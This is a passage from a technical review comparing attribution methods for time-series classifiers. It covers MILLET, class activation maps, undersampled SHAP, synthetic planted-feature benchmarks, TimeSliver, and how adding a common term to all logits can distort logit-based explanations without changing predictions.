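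| MILLET, additive pooling | 14.522 / 0.532 | 24.880 / 0.589 | 10.274 / 0.684 |
| MILLET, best pooling for each measure | 14.522 / 0.540 | 24.880 / 0.591 | 13.192 / 0.704 |
| SHAP, on the instance-pooling network | 1.977 / 0.283 | −0.035 / 0.257 | −4.020 / 0.259 |

Early and colleagues put the "best pooling" row in their main comparison. This slightly favors MILLET because its two FCN figures come from different networks, the AOPCR from additive pooling and the NDCG@n from instance pooling. The SHAP row also takes the best of four, but both of its figures always come from the instance-pooling network.

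The instance-pooling and SHAP rows give the cleanest comparison because they are for explanations of the same networks. With each backbone, the network's own per-step scores have about twice SHAP's NDCG@n or more, and a much higher AOPCR.

MILLET's lead over the class activation map is much smaller and harder to interpret. The two maps come from separately trained networks, so the difference partly reflects chance in training. When Rehman and Mondal retrained MILLET on WebTraffic with InceptionTime, its NDCG@n had a standard deviation of 0.013 to 0.019 between runs. They measured single networks, and ensembles should vary less, but gaps of 0.003 to 0.009 between the class activation map and the best MILLET figure are still too small to be strong evidence of a real difference. Instance pooling is unlikely to do much better than a class activation map, since the two do the same calculation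 in a different order.

The map from attention pooling scored only −1.597 / 0.420 on InceptionTime. Additive pooling computes its logit by the same formula and scored 10.274 / 0.684, so the low score probably comes from using a(t) alone as the map, which leaves out the class-specific part of each term.

### SHAP or its budget?

According to the SHAP documentation, the kernel version, which works for any model, switches off different sets of steps and records the output. It then fits a weighted linear regression, whose coefficients are the steps' attributions. With 1,008 steps there are 1,008 coefficients to estimate, but Early and colleagues allowed 500 samples. Even if the network were perfectly linear, 500 samples could not determine 1,008 coefficients.

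The researchers chose their sets of steps at random. A guided choice would have started with every single step on its own and every set with one step missing, which takes 2,016 evaluations before any other set is tried. They considered this too much computation, and cited earlier work by Early in which random choice did as well or better in some cases. By default, the software uses twice the number of features plus 2,048 samples, or 4,064 for a WebTraffic series. This is about eight times as many as SHAP had in this test, and more samples reduce the variance of the estimates, according to the documentation.

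Switching to the default settings would not have been enough to make the test fair. Since version 0.47, the SHAP software has kept only ten features in its regression by default. Ten non-zero values cannot rank all 162 steps in a window, so anyone repeating the experiment would have to change that setting too.

Computing time is a legitimate part of the comparison. On a dataset of fish outlines with 463 steps per series, one SHAP explanation of the conjunctive InceptionTime network took 6.5 seconds, while the network produced its prediction and map together in 8 milliseconds. With 4,064 samples, the same explanation would take nearly a minute. The WebTraffic test supports the practical conclusion that 500 samples are too few to explain a thousand separate steps well, but it provides little evidence about how well accurately estimated Shapley values would do.

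A shortage of samples doesn't fully explain SHAP's results. A random ranking would give an AOPCR of about 0, but SHAP scored between −4.0 and −6.0 on InceptionTime with all four kinds of pooling. Deleting the steps it ranked highest lowered the logit less than deleting steps at random. Yet SHAP's NDCG@n was better than chance, at 0.25 to 0.28 against roughly 0.14. Early and colleagues describe the negative scores as worse than random and attribute them to the number of possible sets, which could explain an uninformative ranking but not a consistently wrong one. The cause may be that SHAP and AOPCR handle missing steps differently. The standard SHAP software replaces a missing step with a value from a reference input, whereas AOPCR deletes it and closes the gap. If their version of SHAP also used replacement values, its scores estimated the effect of replacing steps rather than the effect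 of deleting them.

The usual remedy for the shortage is to group neighbouring steps and give each group one value. Papadeas, Serramazza and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Evaluation of Factors Affecting SHAP Explanation of Time Series Classification*, compared eight ways of cutting a series into segments, using five datasets and four classifiers. The number of segments mattered more than how they were cut, and equal-length segments generally did as well as or better than those from more elaborate methods. On WebTraffic, segments of 24 steps would leave 42 values to estimate, with about 12 samples for each.

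Early and colleagues ruled out grouped versions of SHAP because they wanted a separate value for every step. That requirement seems too strict here. The shortest window has 36 steps, so segments of 24 could locate it approximately, although they would blur the isolated spikes. The step scores are also less precise than they look, since each ResNet feature depends on 40 consecutive readings. Both measures need only a ranking of the steps, and each step can take its segment's value.

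Grouping may also make SHAP maps less sensitive to the choice of reference inputs. *GroupSegment-SHAP* (2026) took one test series from each of four datasets, changed the set of reference inputs ten times and measured how similar the resulting maps were. Maps from kernel SHAP changed the most, while those from the paper's own grouped method stayed consistently similar. Papadeas and colleagues found that the choice between an all-zero and an average reference input usually made little difference, but for one classifier on GunPoint their two quality measures gave opposite rankings. A repeat of the WebTraffic test would therefore need several reference inputs as well as more samples.

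### Sparse maps and the two measures

On InceptionTime, MILLET beat the class activation map on AOPCR but fell slightly behind on NDCG@n. Early and colleagues suggest this is because MILLET's maps are sparse, highlighting only a few steps. In their Cutoff example, the conjunctive map mainly marks the start and end of the window.

A made-up case shows how sparsity can have this effect. Suppose a Cutoff window is 200 steps long, the network relies only on the 20 steps at each end, and removing those 40 steps lowers the logit by D in total, with each step contributing equally. Map A ranks the 40 edge steps first and all other steps at random. Map B ranks all 200 steps of the window first, with the edge steps spread evenly among them.

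AOPCR deletes about 50 steps at a time. With map A, the first block contains all 40 edge steps, so the fall is D at each of the ten measurements. With map B, the fall grows to D over four blocks and averages 0.85D, so map A scores higher on AOPCR. On NDCG@n, map B scores a perfect 1, while map A fills its remaining 160 places mostly with steps from outside the window, so its expected score is about 0.43. Map A is therefore better at showing which steps this network uses, while map B is better at showing which steps the experimenter changed.

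The mechanism is sound, but there is little evidence of it in the published scores. MILLET's InceptionTime figures in the main comparison come from instance pooling, which has no attention weights to make a map sparser than a class activation map. Additive and conjunctive pooling have these weights, but on InceptionTime both scored lower than the class activation map on both measures (conjunctive pooling scored 11.100 on AOPCR and 0.694 on NDCG@n). Only FCN fits the pattern. Moving from instance to additive pooling raised its AOPCR from 12.841 to 14.522 and lowered its NDCG@n from 0.540 to 0.532. The 0.003 gap on InceptionTime is probably too small to need an explanation.

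### How strong a competitor is a map from the logit?

If most of MILLET's advantage came from scoring the steps before pooling, plain class activation maps would be a weak stand-in for it. The evidence points elsewhere. Early and colleagues started with an ordinary InceptionTime network and added MILLET's components one at a time, on the three real datasets where MILLET had improved accuracy the most. The average AOPCR changed as follows:

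| Version | Average AOPCR |
|---|---|
| Single network with global average pooling | 1.586 |
| Conjunctive pooling added | 1.369 |
| Positional encoding added | 0.840 |
| Repeated end readings instead of zeros | 2.064 |
| Dropout added | 3.164 |
| Five networks averaged | 2.854 |

The new pooling and the positional encoding made the maps slightly worse by this measure. The gains came from the treatment of the ends and from dropout, neither of which requires step scores. These results cover only three datasets, and the order in which the components are added can affect them. Still, the class activation maps in the WebTraffic test came from networks without that treatment of the ends or dropout, and might have done better with both.

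The researchers also compared maps on 85 real datasets from the UCR archive, a standard collection of time-series problems. These datasets don't have labels showing which time steps determine the class, so the researchers could use only AOPCR. Class activation maps scored 5.707, instance pooling 5.600 and conjunctive pooling 5.756, averaged over the three backbones with five networks in each ensemble. With ResNet, class activation maps beat every kind of MILLET pooling. The choice between these maps therefore matters much less than the contrast with SHAP suggested.

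Per-step class scores can also help explain mistakes. Conjunctive InceptionTime was 86% to 100% accurate on nine of the WebTraffic classes but only 76% on Peak, where most of its errors were predictions that the series was unaltered. In some of these errors, the scores for Peak were positive at the right place, although another class scored higher overall. A reader who saw only the final label would conclude that the network had missed the peak entirely.

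A map from the target-class logit is therefore a strong baseline. It takes almost no computation, and its NDCG@n of 0.53 to 0.71 is four to five times the score expected by chance. A method that needs much more computation and cannot beat it has little to recommend it for locating features of this kind. The 2024 test did not show that the logit map beats attribution methods in general, because the only outside method it included was SHAP, which was run with too few samples. It did not test integrated gradients, plain gradients or occlusion. Rehman and Mondal also used WebTraffic in October 2026, but their main results compare only networks that score each step themselves, so it is still unknown whether SHAP would catch up if given enough samples.

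## Attribution methods tested on series with planted features

Baer and colleagues tested plain gradients, integrated gradients and occlusion, the three methods missing from the WebTraffic comparison. They planted a feature in every series and recorded its location. They then scored each map by comparing it with that location, and separately by measuring how the prediction changed when they replaced the highest-ranked steps. The two scores often favoured opposite classes.

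### Two classes with the same feature

Each series has 150 time steps. It is the sum of random noise, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and a feature that occupies one window at a random position. The feature has one of four shapes, whose size depends on an amplitude A:

- A level shift adds A to every reading in the window.
- A pulse is a smooth, bell-shaped bump of height A.
- A sine wave swings between A and −A and repeats every ten steps.
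- A trend rises in a straight line from 0 to A and then stops.

Each of the eight datasets has 1,000 training series and 300 test series, and both classes in a dataset contain the same shape. In four datasets, the classes differ in amplitude (1 for class 0, 2 for class 1), and every window is 60 steps long. In the other four, they differ in window length (30 steps for class 0, 60 for class 1), and the amplitude is always 2.

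The researchers trained ResNet and InceptionTime on each dataset. Both models were at least 90% accurate on every dataset, except that InceptionTime was 72% accurate on pulses of different amplitude. The researchers then used the three methods to explain the predicted class for every test series.

### One score for location, another for perturbation

The location score, AUC-PR′, is based on precision and recall. As we go down a map's ranking from the most important step, precision is the share of the steps so far that lie in the planted window, and recall is the share of the window's steps found so far. The AUC-PR is the area under the curve of precision against recall.

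If a series has five time steps, two of them planted, and an attribution map ranks the planted steps first and third, precision is 1 at a recall of 1/2 and 2/3 at a recall of 1. Joining these points with straight lines, starting from a precision of 1 at recall 0, gives an area of 0.92 under the precision-recall curve.

A random ranking has an area of roughly π, the share of the series that the window covers. This share is 0.2 or 0.4 here, so raw areas for short and long windows aren't comparable. Baer and colleagues therefore rescale the area:

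AUC-PR′ = (AUC-PR − π) / (1 − π)

A perfect map scores 1, a random one scores about 0, and one that tends to rank the window last scores below 0. A raw area of 0.55 becomes 0.44 for a 30-step window but 0.25 for a 60-step window.

The perturbation score is called the degradation score, or DS. It replaces steps one at a time, either with zeros or with fresh noise, and records the probability p_c of the predicted class. It does this twice, once starting from the most important step and once from the least important:

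DS = (1/m) Σ_{i=1}^{m} [p_c(i least important steps replaced) − p_c(i most important steps replaced)]

The number of replacements, m, is the length of the planted window. If replacing the top two steps lowers the probability to 0.6 and then 0.4, but replacing the bottom two lowers it only to 0.95 and then 0.9, the DS is (0.35 + 0.5)/2 = 0.425. Because the score uses probabilities, it lies between −1 and 1, whereas AOPCR has no fixed scale.

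### Opposite results

The location score was higher for class 1, which has the stronger or longer feature, in seven of the eight datasets. The degradation score was higher for class 0 in six of the eight. Both scores were higher for class 0 in the dataset with level shifts of different length, so they ranked the two classes in opposite orders in five datasets.

Baer and colleagues also calculated rank correlations between the two scores. A correlation of 1 would mean that both scores put the series in the same order, and 0 would mean that the orders were unrelated. The correlations ranged from −0.18 to 0.291 across datasets and classes, so a series whose map located the planted feature well was at best slightly more likely to have a high degradation score.

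The table shows AUC-PR′ for some of the combinations, with class 0 first and class 1 second.

| Network and dataset | Gradients | Integrated gradients | Occlusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| InceptionTime, pulses of different length | 0.274 / 0.733 | 0.248 / 0.711 | 0.226 / 0.555 |
| ResNet, sine waves of different amplitude | 0.219 / 0.357 | 0.170 / 0.262 | 0.308 / 0.681 |
| ResNet, trends of different length | 0.004 / 0.129 | −0.018 / −0.024 | −0.004 / −0.013 |
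| ResNet, level shifts of different length | 0.190 / 0.483 | 0.038 / −0.101 | 0.102 / −0.038 |
| InceptionTime, level shifts of different length | 0.033 / −0.002 | 0.147 / −0.101 | 0.025 / −0.183 |

Of the 96 published averages, 11 are negative. Plain gradients, which need the least computation of the three methods, did best overall, averaging 0.30 across both networks, all datasets and both classes, compared with 0.28 for integrated gradients and 0.22 for occlusion. The choice of network made a bigger difference, with InceptionTime averaging 0.34 and ResNet 0.19.

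The scores can conflict sharply, as the second row of the table shows. Occlusion's location score was much better for class 1 than for class 0 (0.681 against 0.308). But when the researchers replaced steps with zeros, its degradation score for the same network and dataset was lower for class 1 (0.231 against 0.561).

The published averages combine two networks whose degradation scores rank the classes in opposite orders on both sine-wave datasets. ResNet's scores average at least 0.5 for class 0 and less than 0.1 for class 1. InceptionTime's scores are higher for class 1, which agrees with the location score. They average 0.43 for class 1 and 0.37 for class 0 when the waves differ in amplitude, and 0.34 and 0.26 when the waves differ in length. Much of the contradiction therefore seems to come from how ResNet responds to altered series, rather than from an inherent property of perturbation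 tests.

ResNet's result is surprising because class 0 has the weaker or shorter feature, so weakening it further should make a series look even less like class 1. But every training series contains a feature, and replacing the whole feature leaves pure noise, which belongs to neither class. The network's prediction for such a series is hard to anticipate, and a fall in probability may reflect how unlike the training data the series is as much as the importance of the replaced steps.

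### When the planted window is the wrong answer

AUC-PR′ is higher when a map covers the whole window, but a network may legitimately use only the edges, as with WebTraffic's Cutoff class. Baer and colleagues note this and suggest it is why both scores were low for level shifts.

Suppose a network recognises a 60-step level shift from its first five and last five steps. A map that ranks these ten steps first and all the others at random would describe the network perfectly, but its expected AUC-PR′ is only about 0.30. The score would be even lower if the network also used readings just outside the shift, because those readings count as mistakes under the mask.

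The mask has another problem when the classes differ in the length of a level shift. The first 30 steps of a long shift look just like a short one. The lower readings after the short shift distinguish it from the long one, but they lie outside its window.

Standardisation can spread the evidence further. If Baer and colleagues standardised each series separately, subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation, the background readings would be lower in series with longer level shifts, averaging about −0.31 for a 30-step shift and −0.57 for a 60-step shift. A network could then tell the classes apart partly from steps that the mask marks as irrelevant. This might explain why integrated gradients scored −0.101 for the longer shifts with both networks.

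In the xaitimesynth paper, Baer warns of this kind of shortcut. High accuracy doesn't show that a network relies on the planted feature if something else in the data, such as an unintended difference in the series' statistics, also reveals the class. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) notes a related criticism, that a fixed correct answer doesn't account for the network being explained. For example, the highest of the 96 scores, 0.750, came from gradients on the 72%-accurate InceptionTime network. The gradient map located the pulses well, although the network often misjudged their amplitude.

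Newer tests address some of these problems. *AnchorMoE* (2026) uses series of 128 steps with four channels and three classes, and plants one or two 16-step patterns in channels that depend on the class. Its masks cover only the patterns that define the class, so a map scores lower if it highlights other signals. It also scores only correctly classified series, so maps don't have to locate evidence for a class the series doesn't belong to. The test still can't show that the network needs the whole pattern.

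### Where the bare logit would stand

Nobody has published a score for the bare logit on these tests, but its expected scores follow from the definitions. Spreading the logit evenly over the time steps gives every step the same importance, so breaking the ties at random produces a random ranking. The expected AUC-PR′ is therefore about 0. The expected degradation score is exactly 0, because "most important first" and "least important first" are both random orders.

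The location score is slightly above 0 for series of finite length. If the area is calculated as average precision, which averages the precision at each planted step, the expected AUC-PR′ of a random order of T steps is

(H_T − 1) / (T − 1), where H_T = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/T

This is 0.031 for 150 steps, whatever the window length. Baer and colleagues join the points of the curve with straight lines, which raises the value slightly. With a starting precision of 1, the result is about 0.04 for a 60-step window and 0.05 for a 30-step window.

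An example in xaitimesynth's *Package Overview* supports the calculation. For series of 100 steps with 30-step windows, the same reasoning gives 0.059. The overview reports 0.072 for random maps of 50 series and 0.052 for the 25 of them in class 1.

An attribution map must score above these figures, but 15 of the 96 averages fall below them. In those cases, the attribution method is worse at finding the planted window than a number that contains no information about time.

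Breaking the ties at random is essential. The source code in xaitimesynth's *Metrics* leaves them in place, so a flat map has only two points on its curve: a precision of 1 at a recall of 0, and a precision of π at a recall of 1. The area under the line between them is (1 + π)/2, which gives

AUC-PR′ = [(1 + π)/2 − π] / (1 − π) = 1/2

The bare logit would therefore score 0.5 for every series and window, higher than 79 of the 96 averages. This score is an artefact of drawing a straight line between two distant points. The table compares what the package's code returns for a flat map on four of its measures with the scores it reports for random maps in the example with 30-step windows.

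| Measure | Random maps | Flat map, ties left in place |
|---|---|---|
| AUC-PR′ | 0.072 | 0.5 |
| Area under the ROC curve | 0.504 | 0.5 |
| Share of the map's total inside the window | 0.302 | 0.3, or 0 if the logit is negative |
| Share of the top 30 steps inside the window | 0.311 | Depends on how the software orders ties |

Only the first measure gives a flat map a large false advantage. The ROC curve plots recall against the share of unplanted steps that a map wrongly includes, and an uninformative map should produce a straight line on it. For the third measure, the code returns 0 whenever the map's total is not positive, so a flat map's score depends on the sign of the logit.

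The problem also occurs outside time series. *Commonly used software tools produce conflicting and overly-optimistic AUPRC values* examined ten programs and estimated that more than 3,000 published studies had used them. It found that joining the curve's points with straight lines can inflate the score when values are tied, and that some programs always start the curve at a precision of 1. tint, a library of explanation methods and measures, instead uses average precision, which gives a flat map an area of exactly π and an AUC-PR′ of 0. Ties also affect the scores of real maps that give whole segments the same value or set many steps to zero.

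The class activation map would be a more useful comparison than the logit alone. Baer and colleagues could have computed it with almost no extra work by splitting the logits of ResNet and InceptionTime across time steps. They didn't include it, so it is not known whether it would have beaten the plain gradients' average of 0.30.

### Earlier tests with many channels

In 2020, Ismail and colleagues found that location and perturbation tests can give different results. They built 70 synthetic datasets by combining ten designs with seven ways of generating the background. Each series had 50 channels and 50 time steps. In most designs, they added a constant to a block of readings for one class and subtracted it for the other. They tested ten attribution methods on four kinds of network, including recurrent networks, which read a series one step at a time, and transformers, which let every step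 draw on every other.

The methods often found the right time steps, but at those steps they tended to highlight nearly every channel, whether or not it contained the planted signal. Many of the attribution maps were no better than random rankings. The maps were much clearer when the researchers rearranged the same data into a single channel, so these failures are weak evidence against attribution methods for single-channel series such as those of Baer and colleagues.

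Ismail and colleagues also replaced the highest-ranked readings and measured how fast accuracy fell. They drew the replacements from the known background distribution so that the altered readings would look normal. The methods that produced the steepest falls often had the worst precision and recall. With one convolutional network, for example, a smoothed version of gradients reduced accuracy faster than DeepLiftSHAP, a variant of SHAP that uses the network's internal activations. But its area under the precision-recall curve was 0.294, compared with 0.344 for DeepLiftSHAP.

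Turbé, Bjelogrlic and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of post-hoc interpretability methods in time-series classification*, objected to scoring attribution maps by location at all. A test like that of Ismail and colleagues assumes that the network uses all of the planted information and nothing else, but it may use only part of that information or rely on other features. They also objected that the classes in that test differed by a constant shift, which a network can detect without learning about order in time.

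Their own dataset is harder. Each series has six channels of 500 steps with a slow background wave. Two randomly chosen channels also contain a faster wave lasting 100 steps, with a frequency between 10 and 50. The class depends on whether the two frequencies add up to at least 60, so the network usually has to find both waves. Each of the other channels has a 50% chance of containing a square wave, which doesn't affect the class.

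Turbé and colleagues scored the maps only by perturbation. They replaced up to 80% of each series with noise during training so that the network would be familiar with altered series. Their main score is the area under a curve that shows the fraction of the class's probability lost as they remove the highest-ranked readings. They used probabilities rather than logits because of a theoretical argument that logits can contain information irrelevant to the classification.

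On the synthetic series, Shapley value sampling, a computationally intensive approximation of Shapley values, did best or tied for best with all three networks. On the convolutional network it scored 0.757, compared with 0.335 for Kernel SHAP and 0.312 for a random ranking. Kernel SHAP fell below random on the other two networks. It had to rank 3,000 separate readings, and its poor results resemble those on WebTraffic.

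### The same maps scored by location

The positions of the waves in Turbé and colleagues' dataset are known, so attribution maps can be checked against them. *Improving the Evaluation and Actionability of Explanation Methods* (Serramazza, Le Nguyen and Ifrim, 2024) does this on a version of the dataset with two extra, irrelevant channels. One of the networks it tests is the adapted ResNet needed for dCAM, the method that shuffles channels and combines the resulting class activation maps. The table gives results for that network. Average precision measures how well a map locates the waves, and "in chunks" means that neighbouring readings in a channel share one value.

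| Map | Average precision, separate readings | Average precision, in chunks | Perturbation score, separate readings |
|---|---|---|---|
| dCAM | 0.396 | – | 0.393 |
| Feature ablation, a form of occlusion | 0.154 | 0.523 | 0.667 |
| Shapley value sampling | 0.131 | 0.584 | 0.416 |
| Kernel SHAP | 0.051 | 0.227 | 0.381 |
| Random | 0.052 | 0.052 | 0.391 |

Among maps that score readings separately, dCAM was by far the best at finding the waves, but its perturbation score was no better than random. Feature ablation had the highest perturbation score but a much lower average precision than dCAM. dCAM ranked first on a second perturbation measure, which also rewards a map if removing its lowest-ranked readings leaves the prediction intact. So dCAM may have been better at identifying readings that mattered little to the prediction than at ranking the most influential ones highest.

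SHAP may have failed on WebTraffic because it had too many steps to rank. In these tests, dividing each channel into 5 to 20 segments raised the average precision of Shapley value sampling from 0.131 to 0.584, well above dCAM, and cut the computing time from 53 hours to about 7 minutes. Kernel SHAP also improved but stayed behind. A map built from the logit can therefore score higher than a Shapley method applied to individual readings but lower than the same method applied to segments.

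The planted waves suit this approach because they last 100 steps and the chunks were 25 to 100 steps long. *CoLaX*, which also assigns values to segments, warns that synthetic series built around patterns may favour methods that mark coherent stretches.

Serramazza and colleagues could not reproduce the perturbation results of Turbé and colleagues. When they replaced readings with noise, all four classifiers eventually assigned every series to the same class. But they had left out the noisy training that was meant to prevent this, so their result shows mainly that the original procedure depends on that training.

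They tried several other replacement values and kept those for which the attribution methods beat a random ranking by at least 15%. This rule makes the ranking of methods clearer, but it assumes that the methods are better than random, which is something a test should establish. The perturbation scores in the table use the replacements that passed, which were zeros and two kinds of average.

### TimeSliver, another logit that splits over time

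Pandey and colleagues compared their TimeSliver network with twelve attribution methods on four synthetic datasets. FreqSum is the dataset of Turbé and colleagues. In the two SeqComb datasets, one with a single channel and one with several, the class depends on the combination of two rising or falling stretches. In LowVar, it depends on a stretch of unusually steady readings in one channel. The table shows the area under the precision-recall curve, without rescaling, for some of the methods. TimeX++ trains a separate model to produce explanations.

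| Method | FreqSum | SeqComb, one channel | SeqComb, several channels | LowVar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.35 | 0.23 | 0.22 | 0.08 |
| Kernel SHAP | 0.37 | 0.30 | 0.24 | 0.12 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.59 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.73 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.64 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.55 |
| TimeX++ | 0.59 | 0.85 | 0.76 | 0.95 |
| TimeSliver | 0.94 | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.99 |

The random method's 0.35 on FreqSum matches the score expected by chance, because two randomly placed windows of 100 steps cover about 35% of a 500-step series, allowing for overlap. On the AUC-PR′ scale, Kernel SHAP's 0.37 therefore becomes only 0.03, and TimeSliver's 0.94 becomes 0.91.

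Of the methods compared, Grad-CAM is the most closely related to the class activation map. It beat Kernel SHAP on all four datasets and integrated gradients on three, but was far behind TimeSliver. Most of the methods explained a convolutional network, whereas TimeSliver explained its own predictions, so its lead may come partly from its network being easier to explain.

TimeSliver's logit can also be split exactly over time. For each short segment k of the series, a convolution produces features Q_kj, and a second set of numbers, Z_ki, records how often the readings fall into each of several ranges. The network multiplies every pair of these numbers, adds up the products over all segments and applies a linear layer:

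z_c = b_c + Σ_{i,j} w_c,ij · Σ_k Z_ki · Q_kj

Changing the order of the sums gives each segment its own contribution:

z_c = b_c + Σ_k [Σ_{i,j} w_c,ij · Z_ki · Q_kj]

Pandey and colleagues modify these contributions to make their map. They divide each product by its largest value in the series, weight it by the size of the logit's gradient, and add up positive and negative evidence separately. This keeps segments with large but irrelevant values from dominating the map, but it also loses the link with the logit.

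Suppose there are two segments and two products, and each product has a weight of 1. The first product is 10 in the first segment and 5 in the second, and the second product is 0.1 and 0.2. The segments contribute 10.1 and 5.2 to the logit. After the division, both segments score 1.5, although the first contributed almost twice as much. The published comparison does not include the exact split, so it doesn't show how much the rescaling helps.

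For real data, where nobody knows the decisive steps, Pandey and colleagues used two other tests. In the first, they kept only the highest-ranked steps, retrained four kinds of network on those steps and measured their accuracy. The table gives the average accuracy over the range from 0 to 20% of steps kept, calculated from the published areas.

| Data | TimeSliver | Integrated gradients | Random |
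|---|---|---|---|
| Brain recordings during sleep | 73% | 71% | 47% |
| FordA, readings from a vehicle subsystem | 75% | 74% | 44% |
| Animal sounds | 57% | 42% | 45% |

Integrated gradients nearly matched TimeSliver on two of these datasets, despite scoring only 0.36 on both SeqComb datasets, but did worse than random on the third. Turbé and colleagues object to retraining because the new network may use different steps from the original. A high score shows that the chosen steps contain enough information to classify the series, but not that the original network used them.

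The other test masks the most harmful steps. On the sleep recordings, masking the steps chosen by TimeSliver raised the target logit by 0.26, while masking random steps lowered it by 0.11. Masking therefore lowers the logit by itself, and the logit rises only if removing the harmful steps more than offsets that drop.

On animal sounds, the logit fell with every method, by 0.07 with TimeSliver and Grad-CAM and by 0.25 with random masking. On FordA, TimeSliver and integrated gradients each raised it by 0.02, with standard deviations of 0.07 to 0.08. Pandey and colleagues infer that most of these series contain no harmful steps. The results are consistent with that, but also with masking doing enough damage to cancel a small gain from removing harmful steps.

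## Two networks with identical predictions and different logits

Several of the tests above measure how far the target logit rises or falls, but a logit can change a lot while every prediction stays the same. Lerma and Lucas (2023) showed this in *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* with VGG19, a convolutional network that sorts photographs into 1,000 classes. They added one connection to a trained copy. The altered network gives every photograph exactly the same probabilities as the original, but attribution maps of its logits highlight the wrong part of the picture.

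### A term that softmax cancels

Suppose we add the same amount g to the logit of every class. The softmax then gives

p′_c = exp(z_c + g) / Σ_k exp(z_k + g) = exp(g) · exp(z_c) / [exp(g) · Σ_k exp(z_k)] = p_c

The amount doesn't have to be a constant. It can be any function g(x) of the input, as long as it is the same for every class, because the cancellation happens separately for each input. Such a function is a common term. It changes the gradient of each logit with respect to a reading x_i:

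∂z′_c/∂x_i = ∂z_c/∂x_i + ∂g/∂x_i

A suitable g(x) can therefore add any pattern to a gradient map of the logit. The gradient of the probability is

∂p_c/∂x_i = p_c · [∂z_c/∂x_i − Σ_k p_k · ∂z_k/∂x_i]

The common term adds ∂g/∂x_i to the first part of the bracket and, because the probabilities p_k add up to 1, the same amount to the sum. These two additions cancel, so the map of the probability stays the same.

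Training can't remove the common term either. The derivative of the cross-entropy loss with respect to the logit of class k is p_k − y_k, where y_k is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. Raising g raises all the logits together, so

∂L/∂g = Σ_k (p_k − y_k) = 1 − 1 = 0

The loss does not depend on the size of a term common to all the logits. Lerma and Lucas conclude that training the altered VGG19 from scratch, with the same starting weights, would produce the same final weights as training the original.

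### The altered VGG19

The added connection computes

g = 10 · Σ_k A_k(0, 0)

where A_k(0, 0) is the activation of channel k in the upper left corner of the last pooling layer. Lerma and Lucas then ran Grad-CAM on both networks. For a photograph with a soccer ball, the original network's maps highlighted the ball, whether they explained the logit or the probability. In the altered network, the logit map moved to the upper left corner and the probability map stayed where it was. The same thing happened when they explained the class "maze" for a picture with lines drawn on grass, and for a picture of a dog.

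The evidence is a few pictures without measurements, but the algebra guarantees that the probabilities don't change, so one clear example is enough to show that the problem can occur. It is harder to explain why the highlight appears in the corner. Because Grad-CAM averages gradients over positions, the new connection raises every channel's weight by the same amount. Under the standard formula, the map should then brighten wherever total activation is high, which need not be the corner. Multiplying gradients and activations position by position, as in Draelos and Carin's HiResCAM, would single out the corner. The published pictures may come from a similar variant.

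VGG19 relies on the corner to choose between classes no more after the edit than before, so the altered network isn't using a shortcut. If a network instead recognised horses by a watermark in the photographs, a map that highlighted the watermark would be correct.

### The same edit on a time series

The following example is hypothetical. A series has four time steps, and a network scores two classes with the logits z_gun = 2x_2 and z_finger = x_4. For the series (1, 2, 0, 1), the logits are 4 and 1, and the probability of "gun" is 0.953. A second network adds g(x) = 10x_1 to both logits. For the same series, its logits are 14 and 11, and the probability of "gun" is still 0.953. The table shows the gradient map for "gun" in each network.

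| Output explained | Original network | Altered network |
|---|---|---|
| Logit | (0, 2, 0, 0) | (10, 2, 0, 0) |
| Probability | (0, 0.090, 0, −0.045) | (0, 0.090, 0, −0.045) |
| Log-probability | (0, 0.095, 0, −0.047) | (0, 0.095, 0, −0.047) |
| Logit minus the mean logit | (0, 1, 0, −0.5) | (0, 1, 0, −0.5) |

In the altered network, the logit map ranks the first time step highest, although no change to x_1 can affect the prediction. Integrated gradients attributions with an all-zero reference input would change from (0, 4, 0, 0) in the original network to (10, 4, 0, 0) in the altered one.

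A perturbation test on the logit would not detect the error. Replacing the first reading with zero lowers the target logit from 14 to 4, while replacing the second lowers it only to 10, so the test would support the misleading map even though the probability does not change when the first reading does. AOPCR has this weakness because it measures falls in the logit.

The effect on a class activation map depends on where the common term enters the network. A connection from x_1 straight to the logits leaves the map unchanged, because the map uses only the last layer's features and weights. But the map's average plus the bias no longer equals the logit, so checking that sum would reveal the added connection.

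A change to the weights passes that check. In *Beyond Softmax*, Oh and Noh (2025) point out that adding Δ to one filter's weight for every class leaves all probabilities unchanged and adds Δ times the filter's output to every class's map. In series A from the earlier example, filter 1 was active only at step 2, with an output of 4. Subtracting 3 from its weight for every class therefore lowers the map by 12 at step 2, changing it from (−1, 7, −1, −1) to (−1, −5, −1, −1). Step 2 goes from being the strongest evidence for the class to the strongest evidence against it, though no prediction changes. Oh and Noh treat the brightening of a map ("additive logit shift") and the reversal of its sign ("sign collapse") as separate distortions, but both come from adding the same term to every class's map.

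### Why do logit gradients look meaningful at all?

Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, had already made the general argument that any function g(x) can be added to all the logits without changing the predictions. They conclude that individual logits and their gradients are "meaningless on their own". But if the gradients could look like anything, why do they so often highlight sensible parts of an image?

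Srinivas and Fleuret propose that a classifier contains an implicit model of its data. One can read exp(z_c(x)) as an unnormalised joint probability density of input x and class c. Dividing by the sum over classes gives the softmax, so this reading is consistent with the network's predictions. If the classes are equally common, the gradient of z_c shows which small changes would make the input more typical of class c. A term added to every logit changes how typical the input is overall under this model, but not the class probabilities. Srinivas and Fleuret suggest that logit gradients look sensible when the implicit density resembles that of the real data.

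They tested the idea on CIFAR-100, a dataset of small photographs in 100 classes, by training an 18-layer ResNet in four ways. The first was ordinary training. The second added a penalty, called score matching, that brings the implicit density closer to the data, and the third added one that pushes it further away. The fourth penalised large gradients. For each network, they replaced the pixels that its gradients ranked as least important and measured accuracy. The score-matched and gradient-penalised networks were the most accurate, and the third network was the least accurate.

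Networks differ in how well they tolerate missing pixels, so Srinivas and Fleuret also used all four sets of gradients to choose which pixels to remove from the ordinary ResNet's input. Gradients from the score-matched and gradient-penalised networks identified the pixels that were unimportant to the ResNet better than the ResNet's own gradients did. This fits the view that a logit gradient partly reflects what is in the picture, regardless of which network one wants to explain.

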